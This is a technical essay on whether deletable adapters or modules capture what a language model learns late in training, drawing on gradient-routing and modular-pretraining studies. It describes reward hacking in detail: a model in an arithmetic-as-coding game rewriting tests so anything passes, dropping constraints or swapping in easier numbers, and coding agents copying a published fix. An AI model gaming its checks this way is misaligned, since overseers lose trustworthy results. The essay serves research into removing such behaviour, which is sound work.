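# Whether removable parameters absorb what a model learns late in training

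## The question and the ideas it needs

Removable parameters are parts of a neural network that developers choose in advance and delete before anyone uses the model. If the model learns something unwanted in these parameters during training, such as how to cheat on its tasks or knowledge of dangerous biology, deleting them can remove it. Since 2024, researchers have built several methods that steer unwanted learning into removable parameters, and have tested them on language models of up to 32 billion parameters. These methods also give the model extra parameters during training, so both the steering and the extra parameters could contribute to a drop in the unwanted behaviour after deletion.

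In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on an arithmetic game presented as a coding task. Each prompt gives the model some whole numbers, a target and two short Python files. In one prompt, the numbers are 44, 19 and 35, and the target is 98. One file has a blank for an expression that uses each number once and equals the target, and the other is a test that checks the expression. The model must return both files, and it earns full reward if its solution passes the test it returned. An honest answer to the example is 44 + 19 + 35. But the model can earn the same reward by cheating, and under ordinary training it learns to do so. It can rewrite the test so that anything passes, remove the rule about using each number once, or substitute an easier set of numbers.

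This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It also happens well outside arithmetic games. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a large model trained by reinforcement learning, describes coding agents that were supposed to fix a bug in a software project but instead obtained the published fix and built their patch from it.

Before training, Ward and colleagues added two small sets of neurons throughout the model. A simple program flagged every attempt in which the model replaced the test with one that trivially passes. Flagged attempts could change only one of the two sets, and all other attempts could change both. After training, the researchers deleted the set that flagged attempts could change, and the model cheated less.

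The fall in cheating after the neurons are deleted shows that the full model needed them to cheat as often as it did. It does not show that the flagging caused the cheating to be stored in those neurons, that they held the cheating and little else, or that no trace of it remains in the rest of the model.

### How a model learns, and when

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the weights, or parameters. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures the error as a single number (the loss) and works out the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Every parameter then moves a small step the other way:

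new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Practical training software adjusts the formula, but the parameters that receive a gradient are still the ones that learn. Developers can freeze a parameter to keep its value fixed. A trainable parameter changes on every example that gives it a nonzero gradient, whether the example teaches arithmetic or cheating.

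The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a series of stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the computing power, the model acquires broad knowledge from an enormous body of text. Post-training then adapts the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from an automatic check, and the cheating described above began with a loophole in such a check. For removable parameters, the important difference between the two methods is that a fine-tuning dataset stays fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's current habits determine what it practises next. A cheat that takes hold early can therefore keep the model from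 ever trying others.

Here "base model" means the model before the training phase under study, which is slightly wider than the usual meaning, the output of pretraining. In the arithmetic case, the base model had already been briefly fine-tuned on examples, and it already cheated occasionally. Deletion can at best return a model to that starting point, so a cheating rate should be compared with the base model's rate, not zero.

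### Parts that can come out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes each position separately. Developers can make part of this structure removable in several ways.

An adapter is a small set of new parameters attached to an existing model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, giving *W* + *AB*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a product of rank 16, the addition has about 131,000 parameters, against nearly 17 million in *W*. An MLP adapter consists of extra neurons alongside those of the existing MLP. Ward and colleagues used two of these in every block, so that the output for an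 input *x* became

MLP(*x*) + *g*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) + *g*<sub>F</sub>(*x*)

where *g*<sub>F</sub> is the removable adapter and *g*<sub>R</sub> belongs to the kept part, meaning the trainable parameters that stay in the deployed model. They froze the original weights. They also set the output weights of both adapters to zero at the start, so that attaching them changed nothing, and whatever an adapter did by the end it had learned since.

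Experts are another candidate for removal. In a mixture-of-experts model, a block holds several MLPs, called experts, and a small learned network, called the router, chooses which of them process each token (a word or piece of a word). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each block has one large MLP that always runs and several small ones for subjects such as virology. The small MLPs resemble experts, but no learned router chooses among them. During training, the subject label on the data determines which small MLP is active. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves some of the model's ordinary neurons and attention heads for removal.

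The word "routing" refers to two techniques that are easy to confuse, and a model can use either without the other. A router in a mixture-of-experts model directs tokens to experts while the model computes an answer. Gradient routing, the technique behind the arithmetic case, masks gradients during training so that chosen examples update only chosen parameters.

Deletion, which papers usually call ablation, means setting the removable part to zero or detaching it. This removes the chosen parameters exactly, but its effect on behaviour is much less exact, because the kept part was trained with the removable part active and may work badly alone. Many of these methods therefore include anchor updates, which are training steps taken with the removable part switched off, so that the model has had some training in the configuration people will use. Without anchor updates, the model might cheat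 less after deletion only because it has become worse at everything.

### Three accounts of the fall

On the capacity account, new parameters take up whatever the model learns after developers add them, simply because they are there and trainable. This is true by construction when all other parameters are frozen, because only the new ones can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite earlier work that freezes a trained model and adds a new module to confine a task to it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, had to plan around the same tendency. They wanted an adapter that held only sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, for a model that could not yet follow instructions. They first trained a temporary adapter for instruction-following, because the sycophancy adapter would otherwise have learned both.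 The account becomes contentious when other parameters can learn too, because it then implies that the new parameters absorb the learning mostly because they are spare capacity, and that the labels have little effect. The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* explicitly raises the question of whether a router is needed, but its own proposal relied on more than spare capacity, since the removable adapter would start with weights that already lean towards cheating.

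On the routing account, the removable part contains what developers steered into it. Examples flagged as cheating cannot update the kept part, so it does not learn from them. This narrow version covers only flagged examples, and real monitors miss a good deal of cheating. Cloud and colleagues therefore proposed a further effect, absorption, in which a removable part already specialised by routed examples also takes up what the model learns from related examples that nobody routed. Unlike the capacity account, absorption requires the spare parameters to have already learned something relevant.

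There is also a deflationary possibility, the spreading account, in which learning spreads over everything trainable, so each part holds some of the cheating and some of the honest skill, and deleting a part weakens both. Ward and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously when they explain why they preferred MLP adapters to LoRA. If two freely trainable matrices are added to the same weight matrix, any example that updates both gives them identical gradients, so they grow alike and those examples don't make either one specialise.

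Even if the spreading account is correct, deletion can closely resemble a clean removal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a base model cheats on 2% of tasks, training raises this to 88%, and deletion undoes half of the change. The change is measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a network's outputs add up on that scale and not in percentages. Training moved the model from about −4 to +2, so undoing half of the change leaves it at −1, a cheating rate of 27%. Suppose the same training also raised an honest skill from 27% to 95%, or from −1 to +3. Undoing half of that change leaves +1, a success rate of 73%. Cheating has dropped by more than two thirds and the skill by less than a quarter, which looks like selective removal even though deletion undid the same fraction of both changes.

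The accounts part company once the measurements go beyond the cheating rate. The table assumes that the kept part still works properly after deletion.

| | Capacity account | Routing account | Spreading account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour after deletion | Close to the base model's rate | Close to the base model's rate for flagged kinds, and for related kinds if absorption occurs | Lower, but above the base model's rate |
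| Wanted skills learned at the same time | Mostly lost | Mostly kept | Weakened by a similar fraction |
| Deletion without routing | About the same fall as with routing | A much smaller fall | A partial fall, much as with routing |
| Elicitation test | No more than the base model under the same prompt | No more than the base model under the same prompt | Behaviour returns, above the base model |

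The unrouted control tests deletion without routing. It has the same added parameters and the same deletion as the routed run, but no example's update depends on its label. If cheating falls as much in the control as in the routed run, the labels did not contribute to the reduction. This comparison is the most direct way to distinguish the capacity account from the routing account, and a routed run alone cannot tell them apart.

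An elicitation test checks whether a prompt that asks for the deleted behaviour brings it back. In the invented example, suppose such a prompt adds 3 to the log-odds of cheating. The model with half of its change undone goes from −1 to +2 and cheats on 88% of tasks, the same rate as before the deletion. The base model goes from −4 to −1 and cheats on 27%. A model that cheats when told to is following an instruction, so its cheating rate means little without the base model's rate under the same prompt. Roland and colleagues use a relearning test to check whether a capability is gone or merely suppressed in a different way. They give the model a small amount of further training on the removed subject and see how much of the capability comes back. This test is meant to find remnants that no prompt happens to bring out.

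Wanted skills distinguish the accounts less clearly than the table suggests. Ward and colleagues point out that unflagged attempts, including honest ones, update both of their adapters, so some honest skill may settle in the removable adapter and be lost with it. Some loss is therefore compatible with the routing account. Their design also makes the capacity account harder to test, because both adapters are new and of equal size. If new parameters attract learning, each adapter should attract about half, which is hard to distinguish from spreading. The capacity account makes its clearest prediction when the removable part is the only new part of the model and the older parameters can still learn.

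The accounts are compatible. The masks could confine flagged cheating entirely to the removable part, while unflagged cheating spreads across both the removable part and the rest of the model.

### Two meanings of "late"

"Late" learning can mean learning that happens after developers attach the new parameters, or learning that happens near the end of a training run. Accounts of whether removable parameters absorb late learning differ depending on which meaning they use.

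On the capacity account, the only timing that matters is when the adapter is attached, because an adapter cannot hold what the model learned before then. In the post on steering vectors, the author sometimes saved time by attaching a fresh adapter to a saved copy of a model that had just started to cheat. The earliest cheating was already in the old weights, where no later routing or deletion could reach it. On this account, once the adapter is attached, it makes no difference whether the model learns a cheat at step 100 or step 1,900.

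If absorption occurs, it should be stronger later in training. At step 100 the removable part has barely specialised, so an unflagged cheat is unlikely to be learned there. By step 1,900 that part has been trained on many flagged examples, and the same unflagged cheat should be learned there more readily. If deleting the removable part eliminates cheats that appear late in a run more completely than early ones, that would be evidence for absorption, provided the late cheats had time to become established.

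That proviso matters because developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on. In their experiments with a much smaller model, Ward and colleagues lowered it linearly to zero. On that schedule, the first half of the steps accounts for three quarters of the summed learning rate, and the last tenth accounts for one hundredth. A habit that forms at the very end may therefore be weak wherever it is stored, and if the spreading account is right, weakening it modestly could be enough to hide it.

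Defining "late" as after the removable part is attached distinguishes nothing when that part is present from the first step of pretraining, as in the language models of Cloud, Shilov and Roland and their colleagues. Everything such a model learns, from grammar to virology, then counts as late. Spare capacity alone would not lead the removable part to hold one subject rather than another, so deleting it should remove a little of everything the model knows.

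## How an ordinary update divides between old and new parameters

New parameters absorb learning only to the extent that training changes them and those changes affect the model's behavior. For a small training step, simple algebra gives the fraction of the change in behavior that comes from each group of parameters. That fraction depends on several factors unrelated to labels, such as the number of new parameters, their starting values and the optimizer that sets the step sizes.

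### The share of a small step

Let R be the trainable parameters that stay in the model and F the removable ones. Let *f* be one output of the model on one prompt, such as the log-odds of cheating, and suppose that a training step on this prompt pushes *f* up. The step moves each parameter by an amount proportional to its gradient and its learning rate, η. That movement changes *f* by the distance moved times the gradient, so the gradient enters twice:

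Δ*f* ≈ *c* (η<sub>R</sub>‖∇<sub>R</sub>*f*‖² + η<sub>F</sub>‖∇<sub>F</sub>*f*‖²)

Here ‖∇<sub>R</sub>*f*‖² is the sum of the squared gradients of *f* over the parameters in R, and *c* is the strength of the push from the loss. The share of F is its own term divided by the sum:

share of F = η<sub>F</sub>‖∇<sub>F</sub>*f*‖² / (η<sub>R</sub>‖∇<sub>R</sub>*f*‖² + η<sub>F</sub>‖∇<sub>F</sub>*f*‖²)

The strength of the push cancels out when calculating F's share of the change. If the gradient norm is 3 in R and 1 in F, and the learning rates are equal, F's share is 1²/(3² + 1²), or 10%. A learning rate nine times as high in F would raise its share to half.

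*LCA* (Lan, Liu et al., 2019) applies the same accounting to the loss of small image classifiers. It multiplies each parameter's movement by its gradient, which divides the total change in loss among the parameters. On a typical step, barely more than half of the parameters moved in a direction that reduced the loss over the full training set, and the rest increased it. So although a group's share is always positive on the example that the step trains on, it can be negative on other examples.

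The worry about unflagged cheating is that learning one cheat encourages another, so an update's effect on other prompts matters. A step on prompt *x* changes the output on prompt *x*′ in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, called the tangent kernel. The kernel is one of three factors in Ren and Sutherland's formula for the effect of a single step, which has an error that grows as the square of the learning rate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates the formula for language models, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis to several kinds of fine-tuning. Since a dot product is a sum over parameters, the kernel splits into a part from R and a part from F, and F has a separate share for every pair of prompts. For example, when a model trains on rewriting a test, F could have a large share of the effect on rewriting other tests but a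 small share of the effect on removing a constraint.

### When deletion removes exactly that share

Training changes *f* by the sum of three amounts: one due to R alone, one due to F alone, and an interaction that arises only because both changed. Deleting F removes the last two and leaves the first. The amount removed therefore matches F's share only if the interaction is close to zero.

*LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) analyses a toy model whose output for input *x* is (*w* + *ba*)·*x*, where *w* holds the frozen old weights and the adapter consists of a trainable vector *a* and a trainable number *b*. One training step changes the output through the change in *a*, the change in *b*, and the product of the two changes, which is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Even if *a* and *b* each contributed half of every step, setting *b* to zero would remove everything the adapter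 learned, because *a* affects the output only through *b*.

Two adapters side by side interact less than this. In Ward and colleagues' model, the outputs of the two adapters add within each block. But later blocks take that sum as input, so by the middle of the network the kept adapter is training on inputs that the removable adapter has altered. The interaction can reinforce the adapters' separate effects or oppose them, as *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) shows for the mixed term when a training step is divided by its source in the optimiser rather than by parameter group.

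F's presence can also change what R learns. When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer of an image classifier, the other layers contributed less than before, especially those nearest to it. A part's share, measured while every part trains, is therefore a poor guide to what it would have learned alone.

Some theoretical work studies when interactions stay small over a whole fine-tuning run. If the weights move little, the model behaves almost like a linear function of them, and the gradients stay close to their starting values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) encouraged this by penalising distance from the pretrained weights, and bounded the gap between the real model and its linear approximation. Too strong a penalty made the model worse at its task, and they note that ordinary fine-tuning does not always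 stay in the linear regime. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but largely kept its direction.

In a fully linear regime, F's share of each update would never change, and deleting F would remove exactly what it had contributed. Absorption could not occur, because it requires the gradients in F to grow as F specialises. A stable kernel for the whole model does not show that F's share is fixed, since billions of old weights can dominate the kernel and keep it steady while a small adapter's contribution grows many times over.

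### What shifts the share

The squared gradient norm is a sum over parameters, so if individual gradients are similar in size, a part of the model with more parameters has a larger share. Each adapter that Ward and colleagues attached to Qwen3-8B has 28.3 million parameters, about 0.35% of the model. If the old weights had been trainable at the same learning rate and every parameter had received a gradient of the same size, one adapter would have contributed about 0.35% of each step. To contribute half, it would have needed gradients about 17 times as large as those in the rest of the model, since 17² is roughly the ratio of the parameter counts. The capacity account is therefore incomplete without a reason for new parameters to have much larger gradients, or a much higher learning rate, than old ones.

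The simplest reason is that the base model is frozen. A frozen parameter has a learning rate of zero, so its term disappears from the sum however large its gradient. If only F is trained, its share is 100%. With two equal adapters on a frozen base, as in Ward and colleagues' work, each should start with about half. Their method relies on this. When the monitor flags an attempt, they block the update to the kept adapter and double the update to the removable one, because blocking one of two equal adapters halves the expected learning signal. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would indirectly act as a reward penalty.

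Starting weights also affect how an update divides. An MLP adapter in their design has three weight matrices of equal size. Two compute the activity of its neurons, and the third, the output matrix, turns that activity into an output. Gradients reach the first two only through the output matrix, which starts at zero, so only a third of the adapter's parameters can change on the first step. LoRA adapters start similarly. In the toy model of Hayou and colleagues, *a* has no gradient if *b* is zero, and if both are zero, neither ever changes.

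The imbalance continues after the first step. Hayou and colleagues showed that in very wide networks a single learning rate cannot train both LoRA matrices efficiently, and that the output-side matrix should usually have a much higher rate than the input-side one. Setting the rates separately improved accuracy by 1–2% and made fine-tuning up to twice as fast. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) found that, of the two ways to start an adapter at zero, a random input-side matrix with a zero output-side matrix allows higher learning rates than the reverse. An adapter's share of an update can therefore depend on a software library's default settings.

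The share formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its usual gradient size. To a first approximation, every parameter then moves the same distance per step, and the gradient determines only the direction. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested this approximation by keeping only the sign of each gradient. With 16 examples per class, accuracy on a sentiment task was 87.6%, compared with 88.3% for Adam, and accuracy on a question-classification task was 85.4%, compared with 79.6% for Adam.

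If all parameters move the same distance, a group's contribution is its learning rate times the sum of its absolute gradients, rather than its squared gradients. Suppose F has one parameter for every hundred in R, with gradients ten times as large. F then contributes half of the total under plain gradient descent, but only 10/(100 + 10), or 9%, under sign-based steps. For the Qwen3-8B adapter to contribute half alongside trainable old weights, its gradients would need to be about 290 times as large as theirs, compared with 17 times under plain gradient descent. Adam therefore makes it harder for a small adapter to contribute a large share through large gradients alone.

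Adam complicates routing as well. It divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its usual size, so if an adapter's gradients were consistently larger, Adam would divide them by a larger number. This would partly cancel the blocking and doubling that Ward and colleagues apply, so they estimate the usual size as if no routing had taken place. Adam also averages over recent gradients, so a parameter whose gradient is zero on one step keeps moving in the direction of earlier steps. Roland and colleagues give each group of parameters its own copy of the optimiser and run only the copies for groups due an update.

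### Whether late learning goes to the new part

The formula has no term for time. If R and F follow the same learning-rate schedule, their rates fall together and cancel. A behaviour that the model learns late goes disproportionately to F only if the gradients in F have grown relative to those in R by then.

The adapter's share of an update can grow, as a small extension of the toy adapter shows. Suppose the old weights *w* also train, at the same learning rate, with 4,096 inputs of size 1 and *a*·*x* equal to 1. At the start *b* is zero, and the adapter's share is 1/4,097, or about 0.02%. The share would be 20% if *b* reached 0.5, and half if *b* reached 1. But under ordinary training *b* would hardly move, because the old weights would correct nearly all of the error first. Examples that update only the adapter could raise *b* enough for the adapter to take a substantial share of later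 ordinary updates too. In this model, then, spare capacity takes a substantial share of ordinary updates only once it has already learned something, which is much closer to absorption than to the capacity account.

Once an adapter has formed features, its share of an update also depends on the behaviour being learned. Its gradients are large when a prompt activates neurons it already has, or when an output it already produces would lower the loss. An adapter that has learned to rewrite tests might therefore take a large share of the update when the model learns a new way to rewrite tests and a small share when it learns arithmetic, regardless of which the model encounters first.

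*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) describes how such a lead can build up in simplified networks that add the outputs of several parallel chains of layers, or pathways. With very small training steps, a slight initial advantage grew until one pathway carried a feature alone. The gradient at each layer contains the product of the other layers in its pathway, so if two pathways each have *L* layers, the ratio of their growth rates is the ratio of their layer strengths raised to the power *L* − 1. With three layers, layers that are 10% stronger grow 21% faster.

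Larger steps can undo this specialisation. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee (2026) proved that a solution in which one pathway carries a whole feature lies in a sharply curved part of the loss surface. If the learning rate is too high for that curvature, training starts to oscillate and part of the feature moves to the other pathways. They observed the same in a small nonlinear network with two pathways. A falling learning rate might therefore favour specialisation late in a run, but they held the rate constant, and their networks are far simpler than a transformer.

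Under this theory, it also matters which parameters start with an advantage. Before reinforcement learning began, the base model of Ward and colleagues already cheated on 4.7% of tasks. It replaced the test with a trivial one on 2.0%, removed the constraint on 1.6% and substituted an easier problem on 0.8%. The old weights therefore started with an advantage on every kind of cheat in the experiment. If they had been trainable, they might well have kept it. But they were frozen, so what the model learned was divided between two adapters that both started with no output.

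Shilov and colleagues measured something close to the share in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a few neurons and attention heads reserved for Spanish. Without masking, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved parameters than in the others, relative to the size of the parameters. The share formula does not adjust for size. The reserved part was about one thirty-second of each block, so if weights are of similar size throughout, it would take half of a plain gradient step only if its relative gradient were about 5.6 times that of the rest. Shilov and colleagues caution that the size of a gradient may not capture how much knowledge it transfers, because its direction also matters.

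### Why the type of adapter could matter

Ward and colleagues object to LoRA because two free matrices added to the same weight matrix get identical gradients. The loss depends only on the sum *W* + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>, so at equal learning rates each added matrix gets exactly half of an ordinary update, whatever it has learned before. Routing would still confine flagged examples to one matrix, but half of everything learned from unflagged cheating would go to the kept one, making absorption impossible.

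A real LoRA adapter is the product *AB* rather than a free matrix. If *G* is the gradient that a free matrix would receive, then *A* receives *GB*<sup>T</sup> and *B* receives *A*<sup>T</sup>*G*. Each adapter therefore filters the shared gradient through its own current weights, so two adapters with different weights can respond differently. At higher ranks, the filter blocks less of the gradient, and the pair behaves more like two free matrices. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the problem to build up even at low rank.

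Two MLP adapters also receive the same error signal, since both add to the same output. But the gradient of each adapter's output matrix is that error multiplied by the activity of the adapter's own neurons. If a prompt activates the neurons in one adapter but not those in the other, only the first learns from it. Each adapter's share of an update can therefore depend directly on what the adapter already contains.

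The evidence on whether the difference matters is mixed. Ward and colleagues tried both types and report weaker localization with LoRA, but give no figures. Roland and colleagues compared them in language models of 100 million parameters, trained from scratch, with three runs of each variant. They built their removable modules both as small MLPs and as LoRA adapters of the same size, and did the same for adapters trained afterwards on a frozen model. Within each training method, the two types retained and lost nearly the same capabilities, and Roland and colleagues conclude that only the training method mattered.

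The disagreement most likely comes from differences in labelling. In the comparison by Roland and colleagues, every example had a subject label and two modules never trained together on the same text, so the problem of identical gradients between adapters could not arise. Ward and colleagues update both adapters on every unflagged attempt, and in their largest experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model, about 90% of the data had no label. Specialisation in that experiment has to persist through many shared updates.

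Labelling may not be the whole explanation. In the LoRA version of the modules, the adapter also shared its weight matrices with the trainable core of the model, and half of the batches on removable subjects updated both. This overlap did no visible harm. Rank could also matter. Based on the sizes that Roland and colleagues give, their adapters at this scale had a rank of about 51 out of a possible 640, far from full rank. The outcomes also differ. Roland and colleagues measured loss on a fixed body of text, whereas in reinforcement learning a slight preference for cheating can grow during training.

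Repeating one of Roland and colleagues' experiments with LoRA modules would help considerably in deciding between these explanations. They trained models with half of the labels missing, and every unlabelled batch updated the core and all the modules together, much as in the method of Ward and colleagues, but they used only MLP modules. If LoRA modules did clearly worse under the same conditions, that would support the argument about shared gradients.

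### From shares to percentages

Deleting an adapter that holds half of a change in log-odds does not halve the cheating rate, as in the earlier example. The starting rates below come from the arithmetic game of Ward and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. The base model cheats on 4.7% of tasks, which is −3.0 in log-odds. Suppose training raises this to 60%, or +0.4, and two equal adapters each contribute half of the change. Deleting one leaves the model at −1.3, a cheating rate of about 21%. Suppose honest success rises over the same run from 60% to 79%, or from +0.4 to +1.3. Undoing half of that change leaves +0.9, a success rate of about 70%.

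| Illustration | Before training | After training | After undoing half the change | Part of the rise lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 4.7% | 60% | 21% | 70% |
| Honest success | 60% | 79% | 70% | 45% |

Again, the percentages make an unselective deletion look selective. To check for selectivity, one should convert all the rates to log-odds and compare the fraction of each change that the deletion undid.

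The 21% is close to the roughly 22% cheating rate that Ward and colleagues measured when they trained without routing and then deleted an adapter. This agreement is weaker evidence for an even split than it looks, because the peak of 60% was arbitrary. A peak of 40% would have given about 15%, and a peak of 90% about 40%.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. A model that cheats on 60% of tasks might have a 60% chance of cheating on each one, or it might cheat almost always on some and rarely on others. Suppose that training moves the log-odds of cheating from −3 to +9 on one group of prompts. Undoing half of the change leaves +3, and the model still cheats on 95% of those prompts. Undoing half can therefore look like a successful removal or like no removal at all, depending on how far above zero training had pushed the log-odds. Measuring log-odds separately for each prompt,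 before averaging, avoids this problem.

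## Adapters trained last on a frozen model

When developers freeze a model and train only one attached adapter, the capacity account is true by construction. Deleting the adapter removes everything the model has learned since the freeze, but it can't remove only part of that learning, and it doesn't affect what the model knew before.

### Deletion as a return to the base model

Setting the matrix product *AB* in a LoRA adapter to zero leaves only the frozen matrix *W*, so the model answers every prompt as it did before the adapter was trained. Elicitation and relearning tests would also give the same results as on the base model.

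A developer could get the same result by saving a checkpoint before training and going back to it, but an adapter is more convenient. One copy of the model could serve some users with the virology adapter attached and others without it, whereas separate checkpoints would each need a full copy. In the 800-million-parameter models of Roland and colleagues, an adapter for one subject had only about 49 million parameters.

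In either case, deleting the adapter also removes what the model was meant to learn. If Ward and colleagues had trained a single adapter on their arithmetic game, without routing, deleting it would have returned the cheating rate to 4.7%, but honest success would also have fallen back to its level before training.

### Scaling the adapter down

A developer can also keep part of the adapter's effect by using *W* + *tAB*, with *t* between 0 and 1. If the model behaved linearly, *t* = 0.5 would halve every change in log-odds, as the spreading account predicts.

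*CFA* (2026) describes this trade-off in a small vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning on a navigation task. It mixed the weights of the base and trained models in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%. Any move back towards the base model reduced the newly learned navigation skill. The paper proposes a method that competes with mixing, but the result matches what a nearly linear model would give.

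Real models are not quite linear, and sometimes this makes scaling down more useful. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, approximate performance at scale *t* as

*U*(*t*) ≈ *U*(0) + *gt* − *ht*²/2

where *g* is the initial benefit of moving towards the adapter and *h* is the curvature, which makes large moves increasingly costly. Performance peaks at *t* = *g*/*h*, and every scale between zero and twice that value beats the base model. With *g* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.5, the full adapter makes the model 5 points worse than the base, while the same adapter at 40% strength makes it 4 points better.

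*Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) reports benefits from scaling down adapters trained on technical text about well drilling. At full strength, such adapters can interfere with a model's ability to follow instructions. Scaling an adapter down can therefore reduce a harm while keeping a skill, if the harm appears only at higher scales than the skill requires. To find out whether this is true of cheating, a developer would have to measure both the cheating and the skill at several scales.

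Scaling is much more selective when each adapter holds only one subject. Roland and colleagues increased the strength of a single subject's adapter from 0 to 1 in their 800-million-parameter models. Performance on that subject rose steadily to about the level of a model trained on everything, while performance on general text stayed flat. The selectivity came from how they had sorted the training data.

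### Adapters on a base that never saw the subject

Roland and colleagues call this design FT-LoRA and use it as a comparison for their own method. They train a base model only on core data, which every user may benefit from, then freeze it. They then train one adapter per restricted subject, mixing in some core data so that the model does not get worse at everything else. The design depends heavily on labels, which determine what the base model trains on and which adapter learns each subject. But the order of training keeps the subjects apart, so no gradients need masking.

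Their simplest test used Simple Stories, about two million short children's stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. They set aside the first four topics in alphabetical order, including alien encounters and deadlines, and treated the other 44 as core data. The models had 26 million parameters, and FT-LoRA had the same total training budget as an ordinary model trained on all the stories.

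They report results as compute ratios. A compute ratio is the fraction of a baseline's training after which the baseline had the same loss as the model being measured. Here the baseline is the ordinary model trained on everything. To calculate the ratio, Roland and colleagues record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup>

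where *s* is the number of training steps. They then work backwards from the measured model's loss to the step at which the baseline reached it, and divide by the corresponding step for the baseline's own final loss. A ratio of 1 matches the baseline, and a better model can score above 1.

Compute ratios magnify small differences in loss. If α were 0.1 and *s*<sub>0</sub> were negligible, a loss 1% higher than the baseline's would give a ratio of about 0.91, and one 4% higher about 0.68. A ratio of 0.69 therefore does not mean that a model lacks 31% of the knowledge.

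The table gives averages over three training runs. FT-Full works like FT-LoRA, but each topic gets its own fully fine-tuned copy of the base model instead of an adapter. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that takes a model trained on everything and trains it to be maximally uncertain about the unwanted topics. The last column is the score on removed topics divided by the score on core stories.

| Method | Core stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning | Removed ÷ core |
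|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| FT-Full | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Modules with gradient routing | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Relative to core performance, FT-LoRA, data filtering and gradient routing removed almost exactly the same amount. FT-LoRA scored lower than data filtering on the removed topics (0.69 against 0.78), but its core score was also lower (0.84 against 0.96). The gap in topic scores probably reflects a weaker base model, since a model that is worse at stories in general will be worse at stories about aliens. It would be odd for FT-LoRA to remove topics better than filtering, because a filtered model has never seen them.

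The weakness comes mostly from the training budget. If the topics are similar in size, the four removable ones make up about a twelfth of the stories. Roland and colleagues trained the adapters with two core batches for every batch on a removable topic, so this phase took about a quarter of the budget. The base model therefore saw only about 82% as many core stories as the baseline, which is close to its core score of 0.84.

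In the larger experiments, the restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Together they had 1% as much text as the core data, so training the adapters took less than 3% of the budget. At 800 million parameters, FT-LoRA roughly matched data filtering on core, kept and removed subjects, and it stayed close to filtering up to five billion parameters. But the shorter base training may not be the only drawback, since a single FT-LoRA run at 200 million parameters still scored only 0.94 on core text.

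None of these scores is near zero, because much of a story about aliens can be predicted from ordinary English alone. Roland and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story that begins with a boy, Samuel, hearing a strange whirring sound outside before dawn. With the alien adapter attached, the model continued with a small ship hovering over the house and an alien stepping out. Without the adapter, the model had Samuel find a time machine and land among flying books. The second story is about as fluent as the first but has no aliens.

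The relearning test suggests that the knowledge was absent, not just hidden. After 75 steps of further training on the removed topics, FT-LoRA rose from 0.69 to 0.77, much like the filtered model, which rose from 0.78 to 0.87. MaxEnt rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost the baseline's level, because it started from a model that knew the topics, whereas the FT-LoRA base had never learned them. Deletion can only work this well if the labels are good, because unlabeled text on a restricted subject goes into the core data and the base model learns it.

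Exact deletion also does not guarantee that adapters work well together. Roland and colleagues trained each adapter alone on the frozen base. When they attached all four at once, performance fell on every subject, including virology. Their routed modules did not have this problem, even though the modules had never all been active together during training. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference.

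### What the base model already knew

FT-LoRA works because developers control what the base model learns, but most developers who want to remove a subject have a model that was already trained on it. If they freeze that model, train an adapter on virology and delete the adapter, they get back the original model with all its knowledge of virology. They could instead train an adapter to suppress that knowledge, but it would have to stay attached, and anyone who could detach it would recover the knowledge.

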